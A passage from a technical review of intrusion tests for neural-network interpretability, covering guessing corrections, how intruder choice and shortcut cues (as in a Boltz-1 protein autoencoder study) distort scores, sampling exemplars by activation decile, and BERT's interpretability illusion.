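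In another part of the study, participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class. They could choose up to three candidates, or none. Accuracy was 72.1% for ConEx, 58.5% for ACE and 34.3% for MCD. With the same participants, MCD did no worse than ACE when they judged whether they recognised a concept, but far worse when they had to identify it in an image.

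### Intrusion, ratings and prediction on the same concepts

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran three kinds of human test on the same concepts in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. Their system, ECO-Concept, is a text classifier that bases each decision on 20 concepts it learns without labels. Each concept gives every word in a text a weight, and the words with high weights can be highlighted for a reader. During training, one language model summarises each concept, and a second marks the words in new texts that fit the summary. The concept's weights are then moved closer to those marks, which favours concepts that are easy to put into words.

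Sun and colleagues ran an intrusion test on every concept from ECO-Concept and three earlier methods, across seven classification tasks. Three raters answered each question by looking at four texts with highlighted words and picking the one that didn't belong, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Raters were most accurate on ECO-Concept's concepts in all seven tasks, from 70.0% on the purposes of citations in scientific papers to 90.0% on film reviews and news. Each figure comes from 60 answers (20 concepts with three raters each), and some of the leads are tiny, such as 86.7% over 85.0% on Twitter posts, which is a difference of one answer.

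The same 42 participants also rated the concepts from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. ECO-Concept again got the highest ratings throughout. ProtoTEx, which explains decisions by comparison with learned prototypes, got the lowest ratings on most tasks but had the lowest intrusion accuracy outright on only three of the seven. One likely reason for the difference is that the rating task showed a written summary next to the examples and the intrusion trials did not, so the ratings were partly about the summary.

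The last test measured whether the concepts help people predict what the classifier will do. Twenty-four participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles on their own. They then saw an explanation made of concepts and tried to predict the classifier's answer.

| Method | Beer: intruder found | Beer: prediction correct | News: intruder found | News: prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
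| No explanation | – | 80.8% | – | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 48.3% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

The intrusion and prediction tests rank the methods in the same order, apart from a tie on news, which is some evidence that coherent concepts make better explanations. But the sizes of the gaps between methods don't match. On beer reviews, Concept-Shap and ProtoTEx differ by less than two points on intrusion and almost twelve on prediction. ProtoTEx and ECO-Concept differ by 25 points on intrusion and about three on prediction.

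Raters may also do well on the prediction test for reasons unrelated to coherence. The explanations include how much each concept contributed to each class, so a participant may be able to predict the answer by comparing contributions, without understanding any of the concepts. This would explain how ProtoTEx reached 95% on this test with concepts whose intruders raters missed half the time. Confidence did not rise with accuracy on beer reviews, where participants were right far more often with ECO-Concept's explanations than without them, but slightly less confident (4.45 with explanations, 4.52 without).

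### Correcting for guesses

Some of the differences between formats come from guessing, which succeeds half the time with two choices but only one time in six with six. The standard correction assumes that the rater either knows the answer, with probability *k*, or guesses evenly among all *m* choices. The expected score *p* is then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*)

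Paulo and Belrose reported 64% accuracy with five choices, so *k*, the share of trials on which the rater knows the answer, is (0.64 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.55. In a 2AFC task, the same rater would know the answer on 55% of trials, guess right on half of the rest, and score 77.5%. The table applies the same correction to other results.

| Test | Choices | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
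| Image segments, Ghorbani and colleagues | 6 | 99% | 99% |
| Image fragments, Graziani and colleagues | 5 | 88% | 85% |
| Beer reviews (ECO-Concept), Sun and colleagues | 4 | 75% | 67% |
| Passages, Paulo and Belrose | 5 | 64% | 55% |
| Several synthetic references, Borowski and colleagues | 2 | 82% | 64% |
| One synthetic reference, Borowski and colleagues | 2 | 65% | 30% |

The correction shows that the 64% for passages is much further above chance than the 65% for a single reference. Corrected accuracy also depends on the design of the trial, so the last column doesn't rank the concepts by coherence. The last two rows come from the same study, with the same task and chance level, but corrected accuracy fell by more than half because raters had fewer references.

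Raters can also have partial knowledge, which the formula doesn't account for. Someone who can rule out three of five passages and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. The formula then gives 37.5% as the share of trials in which she knew the answer, though she never did. The result can even be negative when a list contains a decoy. If one of eight raters finds the intruder among six words, as could have happened with the New York Times topic in which seven chose "taxis", *k* is −0.05.

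The most serious problem is that an odd-one-out rater must discover the theme as well as apply it. A simplified case shows how much this can cost. Suppose that a concept is about stripes, and each picture has a single number for how stripy it looks. Pictures that activate the concept average 1 and other pictures average 0, and in both groups the numbers vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Three raters then face the following tasks:

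- The first sees one picture of each kind, knows that stripes matter, and picks the stripier one. She is right 76% of the time, or 52% after correction.
- The second sees two activating pictures and one intruder, and knows to pick the least stripy. He is right 63% of the time, or 45% after correction.
- The third sees the same three pictures but does not know whether the intruder will be more or less stripy than the others. The best she can do is find the two that are most alike and pick the remaining one. She is right 42% of the time, or 13% after correction.

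The pictures are equally informative in all three cases, but the corrected scores range from 52% down to 13%. Most of the loss comes from not knowing which way the intruder differs. Food scientists see the same effect when tasters have to pick the odd sample out of three. A rater in a real intruder trial knows even less, since the items could differ in colour, shape, subject, grammar or anything else, and the rater isn't told which one matters. The theme is easier to find with four genuine exemplars than with two, but no general formula gives the size of the gain, because it depends on how many other themes also fit the exemplars.

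*Word Equations* (2020), a paper on word vectors with labelled dimensions, reports some direct evidence that raters sometimes miss an intruder because they haven't found the theme. Raters picked the odd word out of five, with or without the dimension's label as a hint. The hint improved their accuracy (*p* = 0.040), meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if hints made no difference. The evidence is not overwhelming, but some concepts with low odd-one-out scores may be easy for people to recognise once named.

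## How the choice of intruder changes the score

Two studies that use the same format and equally good raters can still get different scores for the same concept if they draw intruders from different pools. A pool is the set of items from which the tester draws the intruder, the item that does not belong. The score *S*(*c*, *P*) is the probability that a rater picks the intruder when it comes from pool *P* and the other items are exemplars of concept *c*.

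The stripes example shows how much the pool matters. The other pictures were one standard deviation less stripy on average, and the rater who only had to pick the stripier of two pictures was right 76% of the time. With the same concept and exemplars, she would have been right 64% of the time if the difference had been half a standard deviation, and 98% of the time if it had been three.

### Spaniels against cars, cats and other dogs

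Suppose a researcher thinks a feature of an image network represents spaniels, because the photographs that activate it most strongly all show spaniels. She builds each trial from four activating photographs and one intruder, and her raters can tell dog breeds apart.

A feature's exemplars might all show spaniels. If the intruders are cars, raters will probably find nearly all of them. That result would show that the exemplars share something that cars lack, but a feature for animals in general would pass just as easily. If the intruders are cats, a high score rules out "animals" and "pets", but not "dogs". Only intruders of other breeds, such as setters and retrievers, can separate "spaniels" from "dogs".

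| What the feature responds to | Car as intruder | Cat as intruder | Other dog breed as intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any animal | Raters find it | Raters guess | Raters guess |
| Any dog | Raters find it | Raters find it | Raters guess |
| Spaniels only | Raters find it | Raters find it | Raters find it |

If the intruder actually belongs to the concept, raters have to guess. For example, a retriever shown with four other dogs is not an intruder if the feature responds to all dogs. A researcher can check for this before recruiting raters by testing whether the retriever photographs activate the feature.

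A low score is also easier to interpret with some pools than with others. If raters cannot find a car among four photographs, the photographs almost certainly have no visible theme. If they cannot find a setter, the feature may respond to dogs in general, the raters may not know a setter from a spaniel, or the photographs may be too small to show the difference. Even with a high score against other breeds, the feature might respond to long, floppy ears, and the researcher would need basset hounds or lop-eared rabbits to find out.

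Drawing intruders at random from one mixed pool does not solve the problem, because the most common kind of intruder then dominates the average score. Suppose 90% of the pool has nothing to do with animals, 8% shows other animals and 2% shows other dogs. Raters spot the non-animal intruders 98% of the time and the other animals 95% of the time. If they spot the other dogs 90% of the time, the overall score is 97.6%. If they can only guess, and so spot the other dogs 20% of the time, it is 96.2%. The score therefore hardly depends on whether raters can spot the other dogs, the one comparison that bears on the researcher's claim.

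### Kinds of intruder

Testers have several ways of choosing intruders, and most published trials use one of these or a combination.

| Kind of intruder | How the tester chooses it | Example for the spaniel feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any item in the collection that does not activate the concept | A teapot |
| Same-class | An item from the same labelled class that shows a different concept | A piece of lawn from a spaniel photograph |
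| Top exemplar of another concept | An item that strongly activates some other concept | The photograph that most strongly activates a feature for tractors |
| Nearest neighbour | An item that closely resembles the exemplars but does not activate the concept | A setter |
| Matched on a surface property | An item that shares a property raters could use without grasping the concept | A brown and white cow on grass |

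Random intruders need the least work. Subramanian and colleagues used random words to test word vectors, and the passages that Paulo and Belrose used are close to random. (In a separate experiment, they took intruders from a different activation decile of the same feature, to see whether its meaning changes with strength.)

Same-class intruders suit methods that look for concepts within one class of image. For example, a cluster of wheels from photographs of police vans should be distinguishable from the vans' windows as well as from objects of another class, such as bananas. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used image crops from other concepts of the same class as intruders.

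Intruders taken from another concept's top exemplars are clear examples of something, whereas a random item may stand out because it is dull, such as an empty patch of sky among four recognisable objects. For a similar reason, Chang and colleagues required the intruding word to be probable in another topic. The difficulty still depends on which other concept the tester picks. A tractor and a setter can both be top exemplars of other concepts, but the setter is harder to spot among spaniels.

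Nearest neighbours are the most demanding intruders. The tester needs a measure of similarity to find them, and her choice of measure also affects the results. If she uses the network's own activations, she gets the items that the network represents most similarly, which may not be the ones people find most alike.

A tester can add matching as a restriction on any of the other kinds of intruder. Prouteau and colleagues, for example, matched their intruding words to the topic's own words by frequency. Matching requires the tester to guess in advance which surface properties matter.

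### Easy intruders and hard ones

Random intruders, which are easy to spot, are most useful when a researcher is screening thousands of features to find which ones have any theme at all. A feature that fails against random intruders is a poor candidate for further study. Random intruders are also fairer for comparing dictionaries. Suppose one dictionary has 2,000 features and another has 32,000, and the tester always takes intruders from the most similar other feature. The larger dictionary probably has several features for different spaniels where the smaller one has a single feature for dogs, so its trials will be harder, and it could score lower because it makes finer distinctions. Chang and colleagues raised a similar concern about their correlated topic model.

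Easy intruders hide differences, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' study, where raters almost always found the intruder. Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, argued that a distant intruder also hides poor fit among the genuine items. If four of a topic's words fit together well and the fifth does not, raters will still pick the intruder as long as it is further from the four than the fifth word is.

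Morstatter and Liu tried to recover the lost information by asking raters to choose two words out of six, made up of the topic's five words and an intruder. One choice should be the intruder, and the other should show whether any of the topic's own words stands out. The score is the Shannon entropy of raters' choices among the topic's words, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of those choices that went to word *i*. It is zero if everyone picks the same word and highest if the choices are spread evenly, which they took as a sign that all five words fit equally well.

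The comparison covered 185 topics learned from 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Some topics with perfect ordinary intrusion scores differed widely on the new score. For example, "film, series, show, television, films" scored 1.000, while "canada, canadian, north, ontario, http" scored 0.202, presumably because most raters picked "http". Across all the topics, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09.

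That figure probably exaggerates the difference between the two tasks. The intruders in their examples include "bubblegrunge", "anagarika" and "resynthesized", which a rater could reject just for looking strange. If many topics had near-perfect intrusion scores for this reason, those scores would vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The entropy score is also flawed, because five unrelated words would scatter raters' choices and so score high. In practice it did track similarity of meaning, and topics whose words were further apart in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.84). But it is better at detecting one bad word in a good topic than a topic with no theme.

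Harder intruders would have dealt with the ceiling more directly, but a harder intruder may belong to the concept, as "village" did in a topic about population. Lau and colleagues describe another case, in which the topic's words were "composer", "jazz", "music", "opera" and "piano" and the intruder was "singer". Raters gave this topic the highest possible rating for coherence, but only 63% of them found the intruder.

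The cost of such mistakes is easy to calculate. If a share *q* of the intruders really belong to the concept, and raters guess evenly among *m* items on those trials, then even a perfectly coherent concept can score at most

(1 − *q*) + *q*/*m*

If 30% of the intruders actually belong to the concept, the maximum score with five items is 76%. Requiring that the intruder not activate the concept doesn't remove this risk, because a feature can fail to fire on a good example. Such examples are more common near the edge of a concept. A photograph of a spaniel that a dog feature misses would satisfy the rule, but no rater could identify it as the intruder except by guessing.

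### Shortcut cues in a protein model

An intruder can also be easy to find because of a shortcut cue, a property of a trial that lets a judge spot the intruder without understanding the concept, such as a blurrier image or a shorter text. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) is the most thorough investigation of these cues so far. It tested features of Boltz-1, an open-source neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

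A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. There are 20 standard amino acids, each with its own letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. This makes proteins convenient for studying shortcuts, because a program that compares letters is much easier to write than one that recognises "recipes" or "French text".

Jedryszek and Crook used a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, trained on activations from the middle of the network. They took 150 features that fire relatively rarely, of which 141 passed a screening step, and ran 5,640 trials, with 24 to 54 per feature. Each trial showed five windows of 33 consecutive residues. Four windows came from a single activation decile of the feature under test, each centred on the residue where the feature fired most strongly. The fifth was centred on a peak of some other feature. Anthropic's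 Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the LLM judge (a large language model that does the rater's task) and had to name the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Highlights in the windows marked the residues on which the feature fired. As with passages of text, the intruder needs highlights too. The simple approach is to highlight the same number of residues at random positions. But the genuine windows are centred on an activation peak, so their middle residue is always highlighted, while the intruder's often is not. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a rule that used only the positions of the highlights and picked the window whose middle residue was not highlighted. It found 80.4% of the intruders.

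Such a crude rule could do so well because, when eight highlights are placed at random among 33 residues, the middle residue is unmarked 76% of the time. The rule is right on all of those trials and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is about 81%.

To remove the cue, Jedryszek and Crook copied the highlight pattern from another real window of the same feature, one not shown in the trial, onto the intruder. The intruder's highlights were then as numerous, as bunched together and as central as the feature's real ones usually are. A rule that used only the highlights' positions found 20.4% of these intruders, which is chance level. All the judge's results below use intruders made this way.

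One small cue remained because the transplanted pattern could come from a different activation decile, so the intruder sometimes had noticeably more or fewer highlights than the other windows. A rule that picked the window with the most unusual number of highlights was right 24.2% of the time. The judge seems to have used this cue too, since it found 48% of the intruders in the 898 trials where the intruder's highlight count was the most unusual, and 32% in the others. The difference held within individual features, so it wasn't just that easier features had more such trials. Overall, the cue added only about three percentage points to the judge's accuracy, but the effect shows that an LLM judge can pick up a formatting pattern that nobody pointed out to it.

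### Residue identity

With the highlights fixed, the judge found 34.3% of the intruders. Jedryszek and Crook then asked how much of this could come just from which amino acids were highlighted. They wrote three more rules that did not use the surrounding residues, the protein's name or any biological knowledge.

| Rule or judge | Intruders found |
|---|---|
| Positions of the highlights, placed at random | 80.4% |
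| Positions of the highlights, transplanted | 20.4% |
| Number of highlights, transplanted | 24.2% |
| Mix of amino acids under the highlights | 36.3% |
| Mix of amino acids, sorted into nine chemical classes | 35.1% |
| Absence of the most common highlighted amino acid | 32.6% |
| LLM judge | 34.3% |

The rule based on the mix of amino acids did slightly better than the judge, by two points (confidence interval 0.6 to 3.5), even though the judge also saw each protein's name and up to five notes about nearby parts of the protein.

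The judge and the rule could have reached similar averages by succeeding on different trials, so the averages don't prove that the judge used the same information as the rule. But the two also largely agreed about which features were coherent. Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as interpretable if the judge found at least half of its intruders. Seventeen features passed, and 16 of them also passed when the rule replaced the judge. Of the 111 features that fired on a mixture of amino acids, with no single amino acid making up half of the total, only one passed.

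The most direct evidence comes from 150 trials in which the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the genuine windows. The judge found 15.3% of these intruders, compared with 34.6% in the other trials of the same 93 features. With only 150 trials, 15.3% is compatible with guessing. The rules based on amino acids found only 1% to 2%, because they picked whichever genuine window had a slightly different mix of amino acids. The judge did better, so it wasn't simply following these rules, but it gave no sign of recognising anything else the genuine windows had in common.

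Because these trials arose by chance, they may be unusual in other ways. Comparing them with other trials of the same features addresses much of this concern, but intruders deliberately matched on amino acid would give better evidence. Jedryszek and Crook recommend such intruders for testing whether features capture biological context. Their prompt also had the judge start with amino-acid identity, which probably made it rely on identity more. No human raters took part, and a biologist might have noticed patterns that the judge missed.

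None of this makes the 17 features incoherent. A feature that fires only on tryptophan, one of the 20 amino acids, has a clear theme. But a high score doesn't show that a feature has a more interesting theme. One of the 17 fires on histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence important to enzymes called kinases. More than half of the histidines that strongly activate it belong to this motif, 114 times the share among all histidines in the data, so it does seem to be a feature for the motif and not for histidine. The intruder test could not have shown this, because a feature that fired on histidines at random would have had windows with the same highlighted letter and would probably have passed too. Using histidines from outside the motif as intruders would be a closer test, like testing the spaniel feature against other dogs.

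### Intruders that activate the feature

Jedryszek and Crook required only that the intruder come from a protein that had supplied none of the feature's own windows, so the feature could still be active in the intruder. When they checked, it fired somewhere in the intruder window in 329 of the 5,640 trials (5.8%). Most of these trials involved features that fire often, which are more likely than rare ones to be active in a 33-residue window.

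This contamination made almost no difference to the judge's accuracy, which was 34.3% on all trials and 34.0% without the contaminated ones. Accuracy on the contaminated trials alone was slightly higher (38.3%), when it should have been lower if contamination had been confusing the judge, though the gap could easily be due to chance. One likely reason contamination didn't lower accuracy is that the judge relied on the highlighted residues, and the transplanted highlights need not mark where the feature fired.

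Contamination can matter for individual features even when its average effect is small. One feature fired in the intruder window in 22 of its 24 trials. It failed the test overall but scored 50% on the other two trials, which are far too few to judge it by, so its result should count as missing rather than as a failure. An earlier version of the analysis reported a larger and statistically significant effect of contamination because it matched the judge's answers to trials rebuilt with an outdated method. Anyone who runs such a test should save the exact trials that the raters saw.

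Paulo and Belrose avoided this problem in text by excluding intruder passages that activate the feature under test. That rule is better, but it is hard to apply when much of the collection activates the feature.

### Random highlights in text

However, Paulo and Belrose highlighted random tokens in their intruders and matched only the number of highlights, which is the method that leaked so badly with proteins. It is not established whether the same leak affects their results. That would depend on whether the activating tokens tend to fall at a predictable place in the passage, and they do not report how they positioned the passages around the activation. They also do not report testing a rule that uses only the highlights.

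Text has other possible cues that proteins lack. Random highlights will often fall on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", because these are so common in ordinary English. If a feature fires mainly on nouns or verbs, a rater could notice that one passage has highlights in odd places without knowing what the feature is about. Genuine highlights also sometimes cover several tokens in a row, and random ones rarely do. Rounding the intruder's number of highlights down adds a weaker cue. If the average is taken over the four genuine passages in the trial, the intruder can never have more highlights than every other passage, so a rater could rule out any passage that does.

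There is some reason to think that these cues did not dominate the results. One in seven features scored below 30% with human raters. If highlights alone gave away four intruders in five, and the raters had noticed, hardly any feature would have scored that low. A smaller effect is still possible, such as one that raised every score by five or ten points. The human scores are also weak evidence about LLM judges, which may notice patterns that people overlook. Checking only requires running a simple rule on existing trials. The result would also matter to other researchers, because Paulo and Belrose's scorer is part of delphi, a public software library.

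### Building and checking an intruder set

A tester should choose intruders that would be hard to find if her claim about the concept were false. Random intruders are enough to test "this feature has some theme", but testing "this feature responds to spaniels" requires other dogs. Using at least two pools, one random and one hard, and reporting their scores separately is better than mixing them, because an average would hide the difference. For example, a feature that scores 95% against random intruders and 25% against other breeds has a visible theme, but the test doesn't support the narrower claim.

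She then needs to run each candidate through the network to see whether it activates the concept anywhere, even weakly or outside the part that raters will see highlighted. For hard intruders, someone who knows the subject should also look through a sample for items that belong to the concept even though the network didn't respond to them. A sensible compromise is to remove only the items that clearly belong to the concept and report how many there were, because removing everything that looks at all similar would leave only easy intruders.

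Genuine items and intruders should also be prepared in the same way. If the genuine passages are centred on an activation, the intruder should be centred on something comparable. If the genuine images are crops with grey borders, the intruder should be cropped and bordered too. Copying highlights from another exemplar onto the intruder works for text as well as for proteins, but the tester has to decide how to handle passages of different lengths and highlights that land in the middle of a word.

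The most useful check is to try to pick out the intruder from surface properties alone. The tester writes rules that each use one property, such as the position or number of highlights, the length of the item, the frequency of its words, or the average brightness of an image, and runs them on every trial. If a rule clearly does better than guessing, its property is a cue to the intruder. Handwritten rules can only find cues the tester thought of, so it also helps to train a small classifier on all the surface properties together and test it on concepts left out of its training.

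If the cue comes from how the trial was built, as the unmarked middle residue did, the tester should fix the construction and run the raters again. If the cue is a real property of the exemplars, as amino-acid identity is, it may be the concept itself, and removing it would be a mistake. The tester should instead report the rule's score alongside the raters' and add trials in which the intruder shares that property. If raters still find the intruder, the concept involves more than that property.

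Controls help only if they share the design of the real trials. Jedryszek and Crook ran 120 trials in which all five windows came from different features, and the judge scored 17%, close to chance. This is a sensible check for other kinds of bias, but it could not have revealed the problem with random highlights, because every window kept its genuine highlights. Their positive controls, 20 features known to track a single amino acid, had a similar limit. The judge's 97% score on them showed that it could recognise amino acids, but not that it could recognise the setting in which they occur. A better control for hidden cues would take five genuine exemplars of the same concept and process one as if it were an intruder, replacing its highlights in the same way. Raters who pick that item more than a fifth of the time must be responding to the processing.

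## Which exemplars are shown

The tester must also choose the four exemplars shown beside each intruder. If a feature fires on 20,000 passages, ten trials use only 40 of them, or 0.2%. The rule for picking those 40 can change the score as much as the choice of intruder does.

### Ways of sampling

The simplest rule is to show the passages that activate the feature most strongly, which are usually the easiest to interpret. Drawing at random from the strongest 200 varies the passages between trials but still leaves out 99% of the feature's activations. To cover the whole range, a tester can draw at random from all the activating passages or, as Paulo and Belrose did, sort them into activation deciles and take all four exemplars in a trial from the same decile.

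Suppose raters find the intruder 95% of the time when the exemplars come from a feature's top decile, and 20% of the time, which is chance level, for each of the other nine. A test that uses only the strongest passages reports 95%. The average over deciles is

(0.95 + 9 × 0.20)/10 = 0.275

or 27.5%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes 2,000 passages and the second describes 20,000. The average can mislead too, since a feature that scored 27.5% on every decile would get the same result. That feature would have at most a faint theme throughout, while the first has a clear theme in a tenth of its activations and none in the rest. Only the scores for the separate deciles tell them apart.

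Drawing passages at random from all those that activate the first feature would hide its theme almost completely. Four passages drawn this way include none from the top decile 66% of the time and exactly one 29% of the time, and nobody can see a theme in one passage. A rater who guesses on those trials, and on the others rules out the passages that share a theme and guesses among the rest, will find the intruder about 21% of the time. A theme that exists only at one activation strength is therefore easier to detect when each trial draws from a single decile.

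A tester can also divide the range of strengths into equal bands, but then she has to decide how much each band counts. Weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones, as in this invented feature:

| Activation strength | Passages | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 12,000 | 25% |
| 2–4 | 5,000 | 45% |
| 4–6 | 2,000 | 70% |
| 6–8 | 800 | 90% |
| 8–10 | 200 | 95% |

Weighting every band equally gives a score of 65%. Weighting each band by how often it occurs gives 38%, which is close to what an average over deciles would give. Weighting by total activation, with the middle of each band as its strength, gives 53%. This last weighting makes sense if the tester wants to know how much of the feature's contribution to the reconstructed activations people can interpret, since a strength of 9 adds nine times as much of the feature's direction as a strength of 1.

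The right weighting depends on what someone will do with the feature. For an alarm that goes off when the feature exceeds 6, the relevant score is 91%, the average for the 1,000 passages above that level. For a claim about what the feature responds to in general, 38% is the fairest figure. (None of these schemes includes inputs that show the concept but leave the feature silent.)

Sampling affects descriptions similarly. EleutherAI had a language model describe features from the strongest examples, from samples of the top 200, from random samples of all activating examples, and from a mixture. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were too narrow and did worse on test examples from the whole range of strengths. EleutherAI's researchers acknowledged that this was partly to be expected, because the random samples matched the test examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable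 Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that predictions from such descriptions were much less accurate on randomly chosen fragments of text than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. Dictionary features still beat the alternatives on random fragments, so the choice of fragments did not change which method scored best there.

### Scores by decile

Accuracy on weak activations was much higher for the real features that Paulo and Belrose tested than for the invented one above. Their human raters found 78% of the intruders on the strongest decile of activations and 64% overall, which implies an average of about 62% on the other nine deciles. Accuracy on the strongest decile was up to 20% higher than on the weakest, where it was still well above chance. The 78% figure was the same in their 2025 preprint, which covered 56 of the final 105 features.

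These averages could hide features like the invented one. Each decile of a single feature got only one or two human trials, far too few to show the feature's profile. An LLM judge covered 1,800 features and also did worse on weaker deciles.

Paulo and Belrose then grouped the features by overall score. The best group, with scores above 80%, stayed above 75% even on weak deciles, while the other groups fell more steeply. They took this as evidence that weak activations can carry information about what a feature does. They are probably right, but the grouping itself partly produces the pattern, because a feature cannot average 80% if raters are only guessing on three of its ten deciles. The steeper falls in the other groups are more informative, since they show that many features with a moderate score have a clearer theme in their strongest activations than in weaker ones.

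### An intruder from the same feature

Decile trials don't test whether a feature represents the same concept at different activation strengths. The four exemplars always have similar strengths, so a feature that fired strongly on recipes and weakly on tax law could score 100% on every decile. In a further experiment on 3,700 features, Paulo and Belrose used intruders that activate the same feature at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, had to pick out the one passage that came from a different decile than the other four.

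They reasoned that if an on-off feature has a single meaning, such as one that fires whenever a text is in French, the judge should have to guess, because its strong and weak passages would look alike. For a graded feature, such as one for heat that fires strongly on "scorching" and weakly on "lukewarm", passages from neighbouring activation deciles should be hard to tell apart and passages from distant deciles easy. Spotting one "lukewarm" passage among four "scorching" ones should also be about as easy as spotting one "scorching" passage among four "lukewarm" ones.

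The results fitted neither description. The judge did best when the four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest, finding 51% of the intruders. With the deciles reversed, it found about 13%, which is worse than guessing. When the four passages were weak, it essentially never beat chance, however strong the intruder was.

The 51% figure is enough to reject the idea that most features are both on-off and monosemantic. It doesn't show whether the concept itself or only its degree changes with activation strength, because a judge would spot "lukewarm" among scorching passages as well as tax law among recipes. Paulo and Belrose saw no clear evidence of purely graded features, though they think some probably exist.

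The 13% score is lower than the 20% expected from a judge that saw nothing in the weak passages. The judge probably looked for the passage that fitted the common theme least, and the strong passage fitted it best. For example, a feature for heat might have weak exemplars that mention a mild spring, a cup of tea, a warm welcome and a heated debate. If the strong passage is about a furnace, a sensible judge will pick the welcome or the debate. The low score would then come from the odd-one-out format and would even suggest that strong and weak passages have something in common. A 2AFC trial could test this. The rater would see weak passages as references and then choose between a strong passage and one that doesn't activate the feature, so picking the passage that fits the theme would be correct.

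A difference in highlighting, such as more marked words in strong passages, is a less likely explanation for the 51% because it would probably have revealed the intruder in both arrangements.

### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had found a steep drop for image networks. They studied whether bigger networks and more training data make individual units easier to understand. They tested 767 units, mostly feature maps, from nine networks ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). In each 2AFC trial, crowdworkers saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. The analysis used 76,000 responses that passed checks for attention and effort.

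With photographs as references, raters answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Zimmermann and colleagues found synthetic reference images less helpful than photographs for every network they tried them on, as Borowski and colleagues had found for one network.

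The 80% describes a tiny part of what each unit does, because all the images came from the 0.02% of about a million photographs that activated the unit most strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues prepared 20 trials per unit, using the top 180 photographs as references and the next 20 as the new images to judge. They sorted the 180 by strength into nine groups and gave each trial one from each group, so that no trial had better references than another.

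They then repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme new images, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations, while keeping the same references. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The units that were easiest in the first experiment did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit's strongest activations formed a separate cluster with its own meaning, references from that cluster would not help people judge weaker images. They found instead that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, and they concluded that the harder images probably reflected the same behaviour of the unit. That inference is weak, because two groups of images with different meanings can produce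 one smooth curve if their activation strengths overlap.

Some of the drop would occur even with a perfectly coherent unit, because the two new images became more alike in how strongly they activate the unit. In the stripes example, a smaller gap between pictures was enough to cut a rater's accuracy from 98% to 64%. The experiment is convincing evidence that people who have seen a unit's strongest images can predict little about its ordinary behaviour, but weaker evidence that this behaviour has no theme.

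### One neuron, several themes

Exemplars also depend on the collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a team at Google ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a 2018 language model, and looked at which ones most strongly activated single neurons in its last layer. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels.

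The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described events such as a wartime air battle. In the novels, they described people taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. An intruder test on any one of these collections would probably have given the neuron a high score, but for a different theme each time.

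To check how common this was, the team then had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest for some direction or drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
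| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The second row of the table is more damaging for intruder tests, because the strongest sentences for a random direction formed a pattern as often as those for a neuron. A pattern among the top exemplars is therefore very little evidence that the direction itself means anything.

The Google team traced this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each of the four collections occupies its own region, distinct enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one finding 1.6 patterns per set on average and another only 0.56.

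Some neurons did track the same words in all four collections. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. For 1.9% of pairs, it did so in all four, far more than chance would produce. However, the top exemplars from one collection are a poor way to find these neurons.

This problem persists with sparse autoencoders. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues list confident descriptions of random directions, based on top-activating examples, among the known failures in the study of dictionary features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues tested a related question on Gemma 2, Google's language model. They used a standard set of passages with questions to find features that show whether a question is answerable, then tried the best ones on other datasets.

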